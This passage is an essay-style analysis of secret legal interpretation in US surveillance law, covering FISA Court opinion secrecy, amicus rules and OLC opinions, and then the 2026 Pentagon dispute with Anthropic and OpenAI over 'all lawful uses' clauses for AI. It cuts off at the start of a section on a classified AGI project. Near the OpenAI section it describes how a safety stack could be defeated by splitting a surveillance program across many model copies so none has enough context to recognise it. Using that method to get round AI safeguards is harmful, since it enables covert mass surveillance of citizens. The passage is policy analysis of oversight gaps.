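### Testing the claim that law and facts are inseparable

Before 2013, officials said they could not publish the law in FISA Court opinions without also revealing secrets, a claim that later releases made it possible to check. In a suit by the ACLU, the Justice Department argued that any legal discussion would be "inextricably intertwined" with operational details. The administration began reviewing the court's significant opinions for release in 2010, but more than two years later it had not released any. The Federation of American Scientists' *Surveillance Court Orders Prove Hard to Declassify*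 reports that a senior intelligence official said "we tried", but that no intelligible text of any consequence remained after redaction. Three earlier opinions were already public, but the Justice Department called them "comparatively rare" exceptions.

Two judges supported the claim. In May 2012 Pauley privately read a classified report on Section 215 and concluded that the government could not separate the publishable parts from the rest, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *ACLU v. FBI*. In March 2013 Judge Reggie Walton of the FISA Court told senators that redacting its opinions would leave "a remnant void of much or any useful meaning", in a letter quoted by the watchdog group POGO. The senators had asked whether the court could write summaries instead, but Walton replied that these would lose legal nuance and might mislead readers, according to the Federation of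 American Scientists' *FISA Court Says It Cannot Easily Summarize Opinions*.

Judge John Bates's October 2011 opinion on Section 702 is a good test of whether legal reasoning needs to be secret. In January 2013 the Justice Department refused to give EFF any of it, but the version released that August included the legal reasoning, with details such as the targets blacked out. When a court ordered the government to explain some of the remaining redactions, it lifted many of them, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Other opinions the government later released were also substantial. *Appendix of Amicus Laura Donohue* (Donohue 2018), a collection of rulings, devotes 98 pages to the April 2008 opinion in the Yahoo case, including the blacked-out passages.

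The releases show that at least some of these opinions contained a lot of legal reasoning that readers could follow, but they don't show that officials could have published the same text in January 2013. By August, Snowden had exposed the programs, so the government no longer had to hide their existence. David Kris, in a passage Manes quotes, wrote that the intelligence agencies had considered their interpretation of FISA "so embedded in its factual and operational context" that revealing it would do harm. This is plausible for the phone records, because even one sentence saying that "relevant" covered nearly everyone's records would have revealed the program.

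But officials made a different argument, that redaction would leave nothing intelligible. The difficulty with the phone records was that the rule itself was intelligible and secret. It is also doubtful that publishing the rule would have done much damage. Goldsmith thought that disclosing the interpretation was less harmful than disclosing how the NSA collected and analyzed the records, and the press had reported on the collection years before the leaks.

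Some evidence does not depend on Snowden's leaks. emptywheel's *It's Hard to Summarize Opinions Pertaining to Two Purportedly Unrelated Laws* (2013) pointed out that the government had released only 183 words of Yoo's 21-page surveillance opinion, and that readers could still follow its main argument. They could not check his work, however, because nobody outside the government could tell whether he had left out FISA's wartime provision or the government had blacked out his discussion of it. Part of the program the opinion covered was also public by then.

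The FISA Court rulings that the government released in 2022 and 2023 are a better test of whether legal reasoning can be published without the secret facts, because the government was still hiding the surveillance technique and the type of company involved. Readers could identify the legal questions in both cases. Legal reasoning can therefore sometimes be separated from secret facts without a leak, but the published version may omit something important, such as the type of company that Congress apparently avoided identifying in its 2024 law.

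Whether an opinion can be released also depends on how the judge writes it. The intelligence official who said redaction had failed thought it "might work" if judges put their general findings in a separate section from the classified details. Walton offered to encourage his colleagues to consider writing opinions with release in mind.

### Where secrecy is easiest and hardest to defend

Manes suggests judging a secret rule by its effects on the public and by how far it departs from what a reader of the published law would expect. Other factors are how much detail the government has disclosed, how long the secrecy will last and how widely officials have shared the rule. By these standards, secrecy is easiest to defend for an opinion that applies a familiar rule to one planned operation and that the government can publish afterward. The legal advice on the bin Laden raid nearly fits this description,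 although very few lawyers could check it. A secret interpretation that any reader could have guessed also does little harm. Manes's example is an FBI rule that a law on "toll billing records" covers cellphones as well as landlines.

Secrecy is hardest to defend when an opinion gives a public statute an unexpected meaning that affects many people for years, as the phone records ruling did. The FBI also secretly interpreted a law on "electronic communication transactional records" to cover data that can show a cellphone's location. The public learned of this interpretation through a lawsuit.

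The case for secrecy is also weak once the activity is public knowledge, as with drone killings and the boat strikes. The government had predicted that disclosures about the al-Awlaki killing would do devastating harm, but Goldsmith saw no effect except a useful public debate. He acknowledged there might have been harm the public could not see.

*Illegal Secrets* (Condon, 2014) found that courts have largely let the government withhold information whether or not the underlying activity was legal. For example, the Second Circuit let the CIA keep documents about waterboarding secret because the court considered waterboarding an "intelligence method", regardless of whether it was lawful.

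The difficult cases are opinions whose central rule would reveal a capability unknown to adversaries. Publishing the rule could cause the government to lose intelligence, while hiding it leaves the public with a false idea of what the statute allows. Goldsmith thought earlier openness about the NSA's domestic collection might have made it less effective but given it a better chance of lasting public support. Litt continued to defend secrecy about targets and methods, but he also concluded that the leaks would probably have done the agencies less damage if the agencies had been more open about their policies and decisions.

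## Rules that force disclosure or add an opposing lawyer

Congress acted on some of these criticisms in June 2015 by passing the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection of phone records. The act also required the government to review the FISA Court's important opinions for release, and it directed the court's judges to appoint an outside lawyer, or "amicus", when a case raises a new legal question. Congress revised both rules in April 2024, but neither applies to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC).

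### The duty to publish court opinions

The U.S. Code requires the Director of National Intelligence, in consultation with the Attorney General, to review every FISA Court or Court of Review decision that contains a "significant construction or interpretation" of any law. The director must then make the decision public "to the greatest extent practicable", though a redacted version is enough. The director may withhold an entire decision to protect national security or properly classified sources and methods, but must then publish a summary of the legal interpretation, prepared by the Attorney General.

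The law at first set no deadline. In 2024 Congress gave the director 180 days to finish a review, counted from the day it begins, but set no date by which it must begin and no penalty for finishing late. Critics count from the date of the ruling, which would make the March 2026 opinion on Section 702 due on September 13. The director could argue for a later date, but the Senate Intelligence Committee's leaders wrote in the spring that a review was already under way, so the deadline had passed by early December even counting from the start of the review. Anyone who wants the opinion before the government releases it has to sue.

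The Intercept's *ACLU Wants 23 Secret Surveillance Laws Made Public* reported in 2016 that the government had also decided the duty covered only rulings made after the act. By then the ACLU had identified 23 older opinions that were still secret, on subjects such as government malware and the CIA's bulk collection of financial records. It found them by searching press reports and opinions that were already public.

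For newer rulings the duty has mostly worked. ODNI released at least five opinions under it in 2025:

| Ruling | Released | Delay | Amicus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024, revised Section 702 procedures | May 2, 2025 | 7 to 8 months | Yes | Approved |
| January 28, 2025, FBI surveillance technique | July 11, 2025 | 5½ months | Yes | Denied |
| February 2025, Section 702 collection on drug trafficking | August 19, 2025 | About 6 months | Not stated | NSA and CIA procedures rejected |
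| March 2025, yearly Section 702 renewal | September 12, 2025 | About 6 months | Yes | Approved |
| April 9, 2025, amended drug-trafficking procedures | August 19, 2025 | Over 4 months | Not stated | Approved |

The March 2026 opinion has now been secret for longer than any of these.

The releases are further evidence that officials can separate legal reasoning from secret facts. When ODNI (2025) published the January ruling, it kept the FBI's technique classified but described the court's legal analysis as unclassified. The February ruling depended on a fine legal distinction that outsiders could follow. FISA has a stricter test for information about Americans, which must be "necessary" to an intelligence purpose and not merely related to it. According to ODNI (2025), the judge found that the NSA's and CIA's rules for keeping and searching the data should have included that test, and approved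 the collection once the agencies had added it.

Officials have been less careful about claiming secrecy elsewhere. In their public report for 2024, the courts originally blacked out the number of Section 702 certifications the government had submitted, because the Justice Department considered it classified. By June 2025 the executive branch no longer did, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*, and the courts restored the number.

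### How an amicus works

Under the U.S. Code, a judge must appoint at least one amicus for any application that the judge thinks raises a new or important question about what the law means, unless the judge finds an appointment inappropriate. Since April 2024, judges have also had to appoint an amicus to help review each Section 702 certification, unless that would be inappropriate or would probably cause undue delay.

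The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's list of people it can call on, *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae*, includes Georgetown law professor Laura Donohue, former Justice Department official David Kris and several technology executives. Everyone on the list must be eligible for a security clearance. An amicus can see the application, past rulings and whatever else the judge considers relevant, but the government does not have to hand over privileged material.

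An amicus is much weaker than an opposing party. The judge decides whether the question is new enough to need one and which issues the amicus may address. An amicus has no client and cannot appeal. The government can appeal when it loses, but when it wins, usually nobody can challenge the ruling because the target does not know about the case. The judge can send a legal question to the Court of Review but does not have to. *Procedural Protections in a Secret Court* proposes letting amici flag approvals for the Court of Review, which would choose whether to hear them.

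In 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 to give amici a larger role and more access to documents, but the bill never became law. The Senate rejected a similar amendment in April 2024.

The court rarely appoints an amicus relative to its workload. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted seven appointments, involving five people, in 2024, when the court received 352 applications besides the Section 702 certifications. Most applications concern a particular target and raise no new question of law, so few appointments are to be expected. The judges made no finding that year that an amicus would be inappropriate.

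Judges also push back when there is no opposing lawyer. In 2025 the government proposed 257 applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026). The court modified 82 of the proposed orders, denied 15 in part and denied three applications in full, which means it changed or refused about 39 percent. Almost none of this appears in the figures for final applications, because the court approved all 250 for electronic surveillance and modified only eight of them.

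### Whether amici change results

The clearest known success came in 2018. Congress had just required the FBI to record each search of Section 702 data for information about an American, and the bureau proposed records that did not distinguish those searches from others. Amici argued that this broke the new law. They also wanted agents to write down, before reading any messages a search turned up, why it was likely to find foreign intelligence. Judge James Boasberg ruled against the FBI that October and found the written explanation a suitable remedy for the bureau's many improper searches. The Court of Review upheld the decision on record-keeping in 2019, and the FBI adopted both changes.

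The January 2025 case also had an amicus, and the government lost because the FBI had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using each of the "facilities" it wanted to watch. Two judges had disagreed in secret about the meaning of that word in 2007. The case is weaker evidence that amici matter, because ODNI's announcement does not explain what the amicus argued and the judge might have reached the same result alone.

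In other cases the amici took part and the government won. For the September 2024 ruling, the judge asked them whether a new ban on FBI searches made only to find evidence of ordinary crimes covered data collected under older certifications. According to ODNI (2025), the ban applied only to data collected under certifications from 2024 onward, but the FBI had written its procedures to cover all the data, so the judge approved them. The amici also briefed the court on the NSA's use of Section 702 data to vet foreigners who want to travel to the United States, which the court also approved. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the government had withdrawn an earlier, broader vetting plan after the court raised Fourth Amendment concerns. In the March 2025 review, ODNI (2025) said, amici looked at whether the government's legal theories about drug trafficking would affect its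 other collection.

Two studies of the system's first years were not very encouraging. *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (2021) called the record "mixed at best" and found that judges had appointed no amicus in several cases that seemed obviously novel. Chin, in the *Yale Law Journal*, found that amici had done little for privacy but had not substantially slowed intelligence collection. The second finding weakens a common objection to giving amici more power.

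The amicus rule might not have stopped the phone records program. Judge Malcolm Howard could rely on the 2004 ruling on internet metadata, so he might not have thought the question was new. But an amicus could have raised the problems that the government's lawyers left out.

Chin wants Congress to go further and create a permanent special advocate's office to oppose the government at the FISA Court. Congress considered this in 2015 but chose amici instead, partly for constitutional reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *Introducing a Public Advocate into the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act's Courts* doubted that an advocate would have suffered the injury needed for standing, and warned that the government generally cannot litigate against itself. An advocate who argues but never appeals would avoid most of that difficulty, but would be little different from an amicus with an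 office and staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Reform of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts* noted that even forcing a judge to hear from an amicus could interfere with the court's control of its own proceedings. Congress reduced that risk by letting judges decline to hear from one.

ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) lists checks added by the 2024 law that do not depend on an opposing lawyer. Applications must include information that might count against the government's case, and court lawyers must follow set guidelines when they review applications for electronic surveillance. Certain members of Congress and their staff may attend the court's hearings, and Congress receives transcripts. An official who deliberately misleads the court now faces mandatory discipline. These rules should help most with false or incomplete facts, which the court has had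 trouble detecting, and less with a mistaken legal theory that everyone at the hearing accepts.

### The gap for the Office of Legal Counsel

No statute requires the Justice Department to review OLC opinions for release, set a deadline for publishing them, or summarize the ones it withholds. OLC has only its own presumption in favor of publication, which classification overrides.

A 2002 law requires the Attorney General to tell Congress when the Justice Department declines to enforce or follow a statute because it considers the statute unconstitutional. A lawyer can avoid that duty by interpreting the statute so narrowly that it no longer conflicts with the Constitution, as John Yoo had done when he called FISA a "safe harbor". In 2008 senators introduced a bill that would have required OLC to notify Congress whenever it concluded that a statute did not constrain the executive branch. Goitein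 recounts that the full Senate never took it up. A broader bill proposed in 2022, the DOJ OLC Transparency Act, would have required the Attorney General to publish OLC's opinions, with exceptions for material such as classified information, but it also failed. Congress had enacted no such requirement by early December 2026, and any bill still pending will lapse when the new Congress meets in January.

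A president would probably resist such a law as an intrusion on confidential advice. Judge Paul Engelmayer accepted that a constitutional privilege covered the boat-strike memo when OLC wrote it, so the objection is serious against forced publication, but it is weaker against a summary. The Justice Department summarized the Anwar al-Awlaki memo for Congress in 2012, and when that summary became public, it gave readers most of the legal argument. Extending the FISA Court rule, which allows the option of a public summary, to OLC would be a fairly modest change.

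### Notice and expiry

Rudesill, in *How Americans Can Regulate Secret Lawmaking by the U.S. Government* (2016), described three choices. Americans could end secret law, live with it or regulate it. To regulate it, he proposed these rules:

- The government must tell the public each time it makes a new secret law. The Justice Department, for example, could post a notice that a secret opinion exists, and citizens could ask Congress to look at it.
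- Secret laws expire or become public after a fairly short time, such as four years.
- Congress sees all of them.
- A secret opinion always gives way to public law "as understood by the public", and no secret law can create or expand a crime.

A notice that says only that a secret legal opinion exists would not tell people much. Senator Ron Wyden in effect gave such a notice in 2011 when he warned of a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act, and hardly anyone outside the government could act on it. A more detailed notice might alert the people under surveillance. But people need to know that a document exists before they can try to get it. EFF could sue for OLC's 2010 opinion on phone records only because an inspector general had mentioned it.

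Automatic expiry would make somebody read the opinion again. Officials might renew it out of habit, though, as President Bush did with Stellar Wind every month or so and the FISA Court did with the phone records program every 90 days. Renewal works better when someone new reviews the legal reasoning. In 2007 Judge Roger Vinson rejected a theory that another judge had accepted months earlier, and OLC's review of Stellar Wind began after Yoo left. With a four-year limit, a new administration would often make the decision. But if an opinion lapsed during an operation, officials could be unsure whether they were still legally protected, so the rule would need a short grace period.

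The rule about public understanding would be the hardest to apply. It would have barred the phone records program if the public had a clear understanding of "relevant", but people seldom agree on what a vague word means until a court has applied it.

### A stricter standard for secrecy

Goitein's more detailed plan would let the government keep a legal rule secret only if disclosure was "highly likely" to lead, directly or indirectly, to death, serious injury, or significant economic or property damage. Expected damage to national security, the ordinary test for classifying a document, would no longer be enough. A panel of senior officials from several agencies would decide, so that the agency that wanted the secret would not have the final word. A similar panel already hears appeals when agencies refuse to declassify documents, and Goitein thinks its record shows that agencies are healthily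 skeptical of one another's claims.

An intelligence official would object that the main harm from disclosure is often the loss of a source of information, and nobody can show in advance that a particular loss will get someone killed. The word "indirectly" might let the panel count such losses. But if the panel counted them generously, the new standard would not be much stricter than the old one. The panel's members would also all come from the executive branch, and they would have to be given access to the most sensitive programs before they could judge anything.

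Goitein would ban secrecy outright, whatever the panel thought, for pure legal analysis with no sensitive facts and for any interpretation that exempts the executive branch from a statute or stretches a statute's words beyond their ordinary meaning. This targets the worst cases, including Yoo's opinions. But lawyers who stretch a word rarely admit it. Judge Claire Eagan believed she was giving "relevant" its ordinary meaning when she upheld the phone records program. The ban would therefore need an enforcer with no stake in the answer. It would also require publication even where the interpretation itself reveals an unknown capability. Goitein accepts this because she considers the harm that secrecy does to self-government too great.

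Any secret rule that survived would last four years, and the panel could renew it twice, by unanimous vote, for a maximum of twelve years. On that schedule, the phone records ruling of May 2006 would have come up for renewal in 2010, and a single dissenting agency could have made it public three years before Edward Snowden did. With two renewals, it could have stayed secret until 2018. A fixed limit does not vary with how long a technique stays useful, though the government could presumably still redact the technical facts.

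Goitein's last two proposals would be easier to adopt. The executive branch would share each new secret rule immediately with Congress, the courts and independent oversight bodies. Each office would also publish an index of its secret rules by date and general subject. Even an entry as vague as "surveillance, 2006" might reveal something about a compartmented program, so the index would have to leave some entries almost blank. But publishing an index would force OLC to compile a complete list of its secret opinions, which it does not have.

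### Hidden rules in Britain and Germany

European governments also keep surveillance rules secret, but they must meet a legal standard that American courts do not apply. The European Convention on Human Rights allows a government to interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law". In *Malone v. United Kingdom* (1984), a case about phone tapping, the European Court of Human Rights held that this requires law that people can find and whose effects they can reasonably foresee. The law must be clear enough to show the circumstances and conditions in which officials may tap phones, though people need not be able to predict when the police will listen to them.

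In *Liberty v. United Kingdom* (2008), Britain argued that publishing its internal rules for handling intercepted messages could endanger security. The European Court of Human Rights was not convinced, because Germany had put comparable rules in a statute and Britain had since published parts of a code of practice, apparently without harm.

The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against Britain's intelligence agencies, has applied the same test. Claimants do not have to prove that anyone spied on them. The tribunal can assume for argument's sake that the alleged surveillance took place and decide whether it would be lawful, which avoids the obstacle that defeated the plaintiffs in *Clapper v. Amnesty International*. In February 2015, in its first ruling against the agencies, the tribunal held that Britain's arrangements for receiving data from the NSA had violated the convention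 because the public did not know the safeguards. But the government had disclosed a short description of the safeguards during the case, and the tribunal held that this made the arrangements lawful from then on.

A second case closely resembles that of Section 215. A British telecommunications act of 1984 let ministers give phone companies general directions in the interests of national security. For more than a decade, the government secretly used this power to collect phone and internet records in bulk. In October 2016 the tribunal found that the act's wording permitted the collection, but that it had breached the convention until the government acknowledged it in November 2015. An American court has to ask only whether the statute allows a program, but under the European test, a program that the statute allows can still be unlawful if nobody could have foreseen that the statute would be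 read that way.

Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, intercepted satellite communications at its station in Bad Aibling, Bavaria, and shared some of the data with the NSA. Its leadership secretly reasoned that the usual German legal limits did not apply because the agency was collecting the data in space, where the satellites were. The theory came out in 2014, when a parliamentary committee investigating NSA surveillance questioned BND officials. The agency's data protection officer testified that she disagreed with it but had not persuaded her superiors.

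Her testimony let legislators and the press examine the theory while the agency was still relying on it. Germany's parliament passed explicit rules for this kind of surveillance in 2016. The Constitutional Court struck them down in May 2020, holding that the constitution's protection of private communications binds German authorities even when they spy on foreigners abroad.

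## What "all lawful uses" means in government contracts for AI

A company that supplies technology to the government can also try to limit how officials use it. In early 2026 the Pentagon had a dispute over such limits with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The Pentagon wanted an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets the government use an AI model for any purpose the law permits. What such a clause allows depends on how the government interprets the law, and that interpretation may be classified.

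### The Pentagon's demand

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for them, and by January 2026 they could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. Anthropic still excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could choose a target and fire without a human decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the exclusions as "purely contractual". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

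In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. On January 9 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He also wrote that AI had changed what surveillance could do "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

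Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had other vendors, who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would bar it from military work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation.

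A Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, had said that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", the radio station WFMD reported. But officials use "mass surveillance" to mean searching their databases in bulk, not building them, according to *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on Astral Codex Ten by anonymous writers who consulted an expert in national security law. If both sides had meant the same thing by the term, the Pentagon would have lost nothing by agreeing to exclude it. Officials can also buy data about Americans from companies and analyze most of it as they like. Until recently, nobody had the staff to read it all. An AI model could read it and give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score, which the writers believe current law would allow.

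The main disagreement seems to have been over bulk data. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon's bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* cites a report in *The Atlantic* that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude to analyze Americans' location data, credit card transactions and Google searches. The Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, gave a different account, saying Anthropic's wording would have stopped employees from searching LinkedIn or using public databases to recruit people.

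### The wording of OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said it had reached its own deal with the Pentagon. It published some of the terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), using the administration's name for the Defense Department. OpenAI announced three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions.

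The published clauses let the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law". They bar the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own only where "law, regulation, or Department policy" requires human control. The main policy is a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive.

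When the Pentagon handles private information for intelligence work, it must comply with the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and its own directives requiring a defined foreign intelligence purpose. The executive branch controls many of these rules. The Pentagon writes the directives, and the president can change Executive Order 12333 or, in OLC's view, depart from it without telling the public. Only Congress can amend FISA, but OLC and the FISA Court can interpret it in secret. Understanding AI points out that all these authorities were in place when the NSA was collecting millions of Americans' phone records.

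The contract also forbids "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". The word "unconstrained" suggests that the Pentagon may monitor everyone as long as it follows some rules. The phone records program might have passed this test, since it had court orders and a rule on searches. The phrase "as consistent with these authorities" could mean either that the ban agrees with the listed authorities or that it goes only as far as they do and so adds nothing to them.

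On March 2 OpenAI announced an amendment that bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal data bought from companies.

This closed a real gap. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, had dismissed worries about commercial data, saying the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to analyze it at scale. But according to Understanding AI, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had bought databases of Americans' phone locations. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the government needed a warrant to get such data from a phone carrier, but the agency concluded in an internal memo that the ruling did not apply to data it bought.

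The amendment still leaves room for interpretation because it begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and bans only what is "intentional" or "deliberate". In 2011 Judge John Bates held that the NSA was not intentionally collecting domestic messages that its equipment could not identify as domestic. The Pentagon could similarly argue that it was looking for foreigners in a mixed set of data and had not deliberately monitored the Americans in it.

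OpenAI added that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the services without a new agreement. This is a substantial limit, but the two sentences of new contract text that OpenAI published do not include it. The limit also covers who may use the model but not where the data comes from, so a military command might still be able to run the model on messages the NSA had collected.

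### How a secret opinion could change a clause

The ban on "unconstrained monitoring" can illustrate how a classified interpretation might work. The following example is hypothetical, and nobody has reported such an opinion. Suppose a military command holds a large set of messages collected abroad, many of them to or from Americans. It wants the model to read them all and flag anyone who seems to be helping a foreign government. A member of the public would probably assume that the contract forbids this. Government lawyers could conclude otherwise in a classified opinion:

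1. The government collected the messages lawfully because it was targeting foreigners, so the command may analyze them for a foreign intelligence purpose.
2. "Monitoring" begins only when a person looks at a result, so the model can read every message without monitoring anyone.
3. An analyst needs a supervisor's approval to open a result about an American, so any monitoring that follows is not "unconstrained".

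Officials have made arguments similar to the second step, though it may look far-fetched. They have used "collect" to mean searching data they already hold, and have argued that choosing an American's name from a filter was not a query.

The command could then have the model read all the Americans' messages without any change to the contract. OpenAI's lawyers could not dispute the classified opinion unless the government gave them access to it. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon violated it, but the Pentagon would believe it was complying. A judge might reject the opinion's reasoning, but only if someone learned of the program and managed to sue.

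OpenAI says its contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so a later change in the law would not loosen the limits. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) examines whether a contract can do this. A post on Astral Codex Ten gives reasons to doubt that this one does. The contract gives a date for the weapons directive but none for "all lawful purposes", and the expert consulted for the post was very skeptical that the permitted uses would stay the same if the law changed.

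Even if a contract successfully froze the law as it stood at signing, secret interpretations would remain a problem. Lawyers who write secret opinions normally claim to explain what the law already means, so they could say that nothing had changed since the contract was signed. Some secret interpretations may also have been in force at signing. Senator Ron Wyden has warned of one on Section 702 that several administrations have refused to declassify.

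Besides the contract's text, OpenAI relies on running the models on cloud servers with its own safety software, which it calls its "safety stack", and on assigning engineers with security clearances to work with the government. These measures could succeed where the contract fails, because software that blocks bulk analysis of Americans' messages would work regardless of what the lawyers had concluded. Understanding AI gives reasons they might fail. The government could divide a surveillance program among many copies of a model, so that no copy had enough context to recognize it. An engineer who noticed would have to risk prosecution to blow the whistle on a classified program. The engineer might also have no access to the legal opinion behind the program, and so be unable to check the government's claim that it was lawful.

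### Limits on conduct

Anthropic's two exclusions described conduct, so its ban on mass surveillance of Americans would have applied even if officials considered the surveillance legal. A ban only on unlawful surveillance covers less whenever officials find more surveillance lawful. In the example above, a term that forbade the Pentagon to run the model on the messages of Americans who were not under investigation would have ruled out the command's plan, whatever the command's lawyers thought of FISA or the executive order.

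Contract terms that describe conduct also need interpretation, and officials could privately decide that a program was too selective to count as "mass" surveillance. But an OLC opinion on a statute would not settle what a company and the Pentagon had meant by a phrase in their contract, and the company would at least know its own intent.

The greater weakness is enforcement, because Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude. Broad terms can also forbid harmless work, which was Michael's complaint about the LinkedIn searches. A narrower term could allow searches of public profiles for hiring and still ban analysis of millions of people's location records, but the two sides would have to agree on many such details.

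### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's supporters argue that elected officials, Congress and the courts should decide how the military uses its tools, because a company's executives do not answer to voters. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* to the uncertainty that arises when a crucial supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

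The Pentagon could cite news reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a military contractor, about the use of Anthropic's technology in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Even so, commanders reasonably want to settle such questions before an operation begins.

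Amodei accepted part of this argument. He wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies", makes military decisions, and he later said that setting limits on surveillance was ultimately Congress's job.

Those who distrust the "all lawful uses" clause cite the surveillance record. Understanding AI recalls James Clapper's false answer to Senator Wyden in 2013 and the phone records ruling. It also says many officials believed that FISA Court approval and briefings for congressional leaders were a fair substitute for public debate. But a later government with worse motives could inherit the same tools.

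The case for letting elected government set the limits is strong when legislators and judges can see how officials interpret the law. When the interpretation is secret, a few executive branch lawyers may effectively set the limits. A supplier's refusal does little to fix this, because the Pentagon can go elsewhere. It already had a deal with xAI that placed few restrictions on military use, and Understanding AI notes that models anyone can download are good enough for much surveillance work. A statute describing the forbidden conduct would bind every agency, whichever model it used, but officials could reinterpret that in secret too unless Congress made them publish their interpretations.

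### The court rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two procurement statutes to exclude Anthropic, so the company filed two cases on March 9. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under one of the statutes. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war.

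Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in the California case on August 27. She held that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond first. She also found that Anthropic was not a supply chain risk as the older statute defines the term. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

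On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the other law by two votes to one. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas interpreted a 2018 statute that covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and held that this includes restrictions a company trains into its model with good intentions. He wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic said it could not switch Claude off remotely. The court answered that the Pentagon would need new versions, and that Anthropic's training would shape each one.

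The majority also rejected the free speech claim. Katsas, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), points out that the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract in 2025 despite its public advocacy, and acted against the company only after it refused the clause.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law targeted subversive and deceptive acts and did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and risking the label. If OpenAI's safety software blocked a use that the Pentagon considered lawful, the Pentagon might cite the majority's reasoning to exclude OpenAI too.

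On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) argued that the law's legislative history pointed to different threats from the ones the majority described. The request was apparently still pending on November 20, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. Morse noted that the full court had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion remained in force in the meantime.

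The two decisions are compatible. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the older, narrower statute. Henderson did not decide the free speech question because she thought the 2018 law did not authorize the exclusion. Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendors, so even her ruling does not stop it from insisting on an "all lawful uses" clause.

Neither decision settles whether bulk analysis of Americans' data with AI would be lawful, or who decides when a supplier and the Pentagon disagree about that. Anthropic never accepted the clause, so the judges did not have to interpret it. A company that had accepted the clause could ask a court to interpret it, but would first have to learn of the disputed use. If that use were classified, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege.

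## How secret legal opinions could shape a classified AGI project

The Pentagon had to argue with Anthropic over its restrictions because Anthropic, a private company, had built the model. A government that built its own model would not need a supplier's agreement. Some researchers expect the United States to start a national project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. If that project were classified, its lawyers' opinions probably would be too. Those opinions could determine what data the project used for training, whose computers the government took for it, and what the finished system was allowed to do.

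### What the government has announced

As of early December 2026, the US government had not confirmed any classified project to build AGI. Some of its public steps would help such a project, but they also make sense without one.

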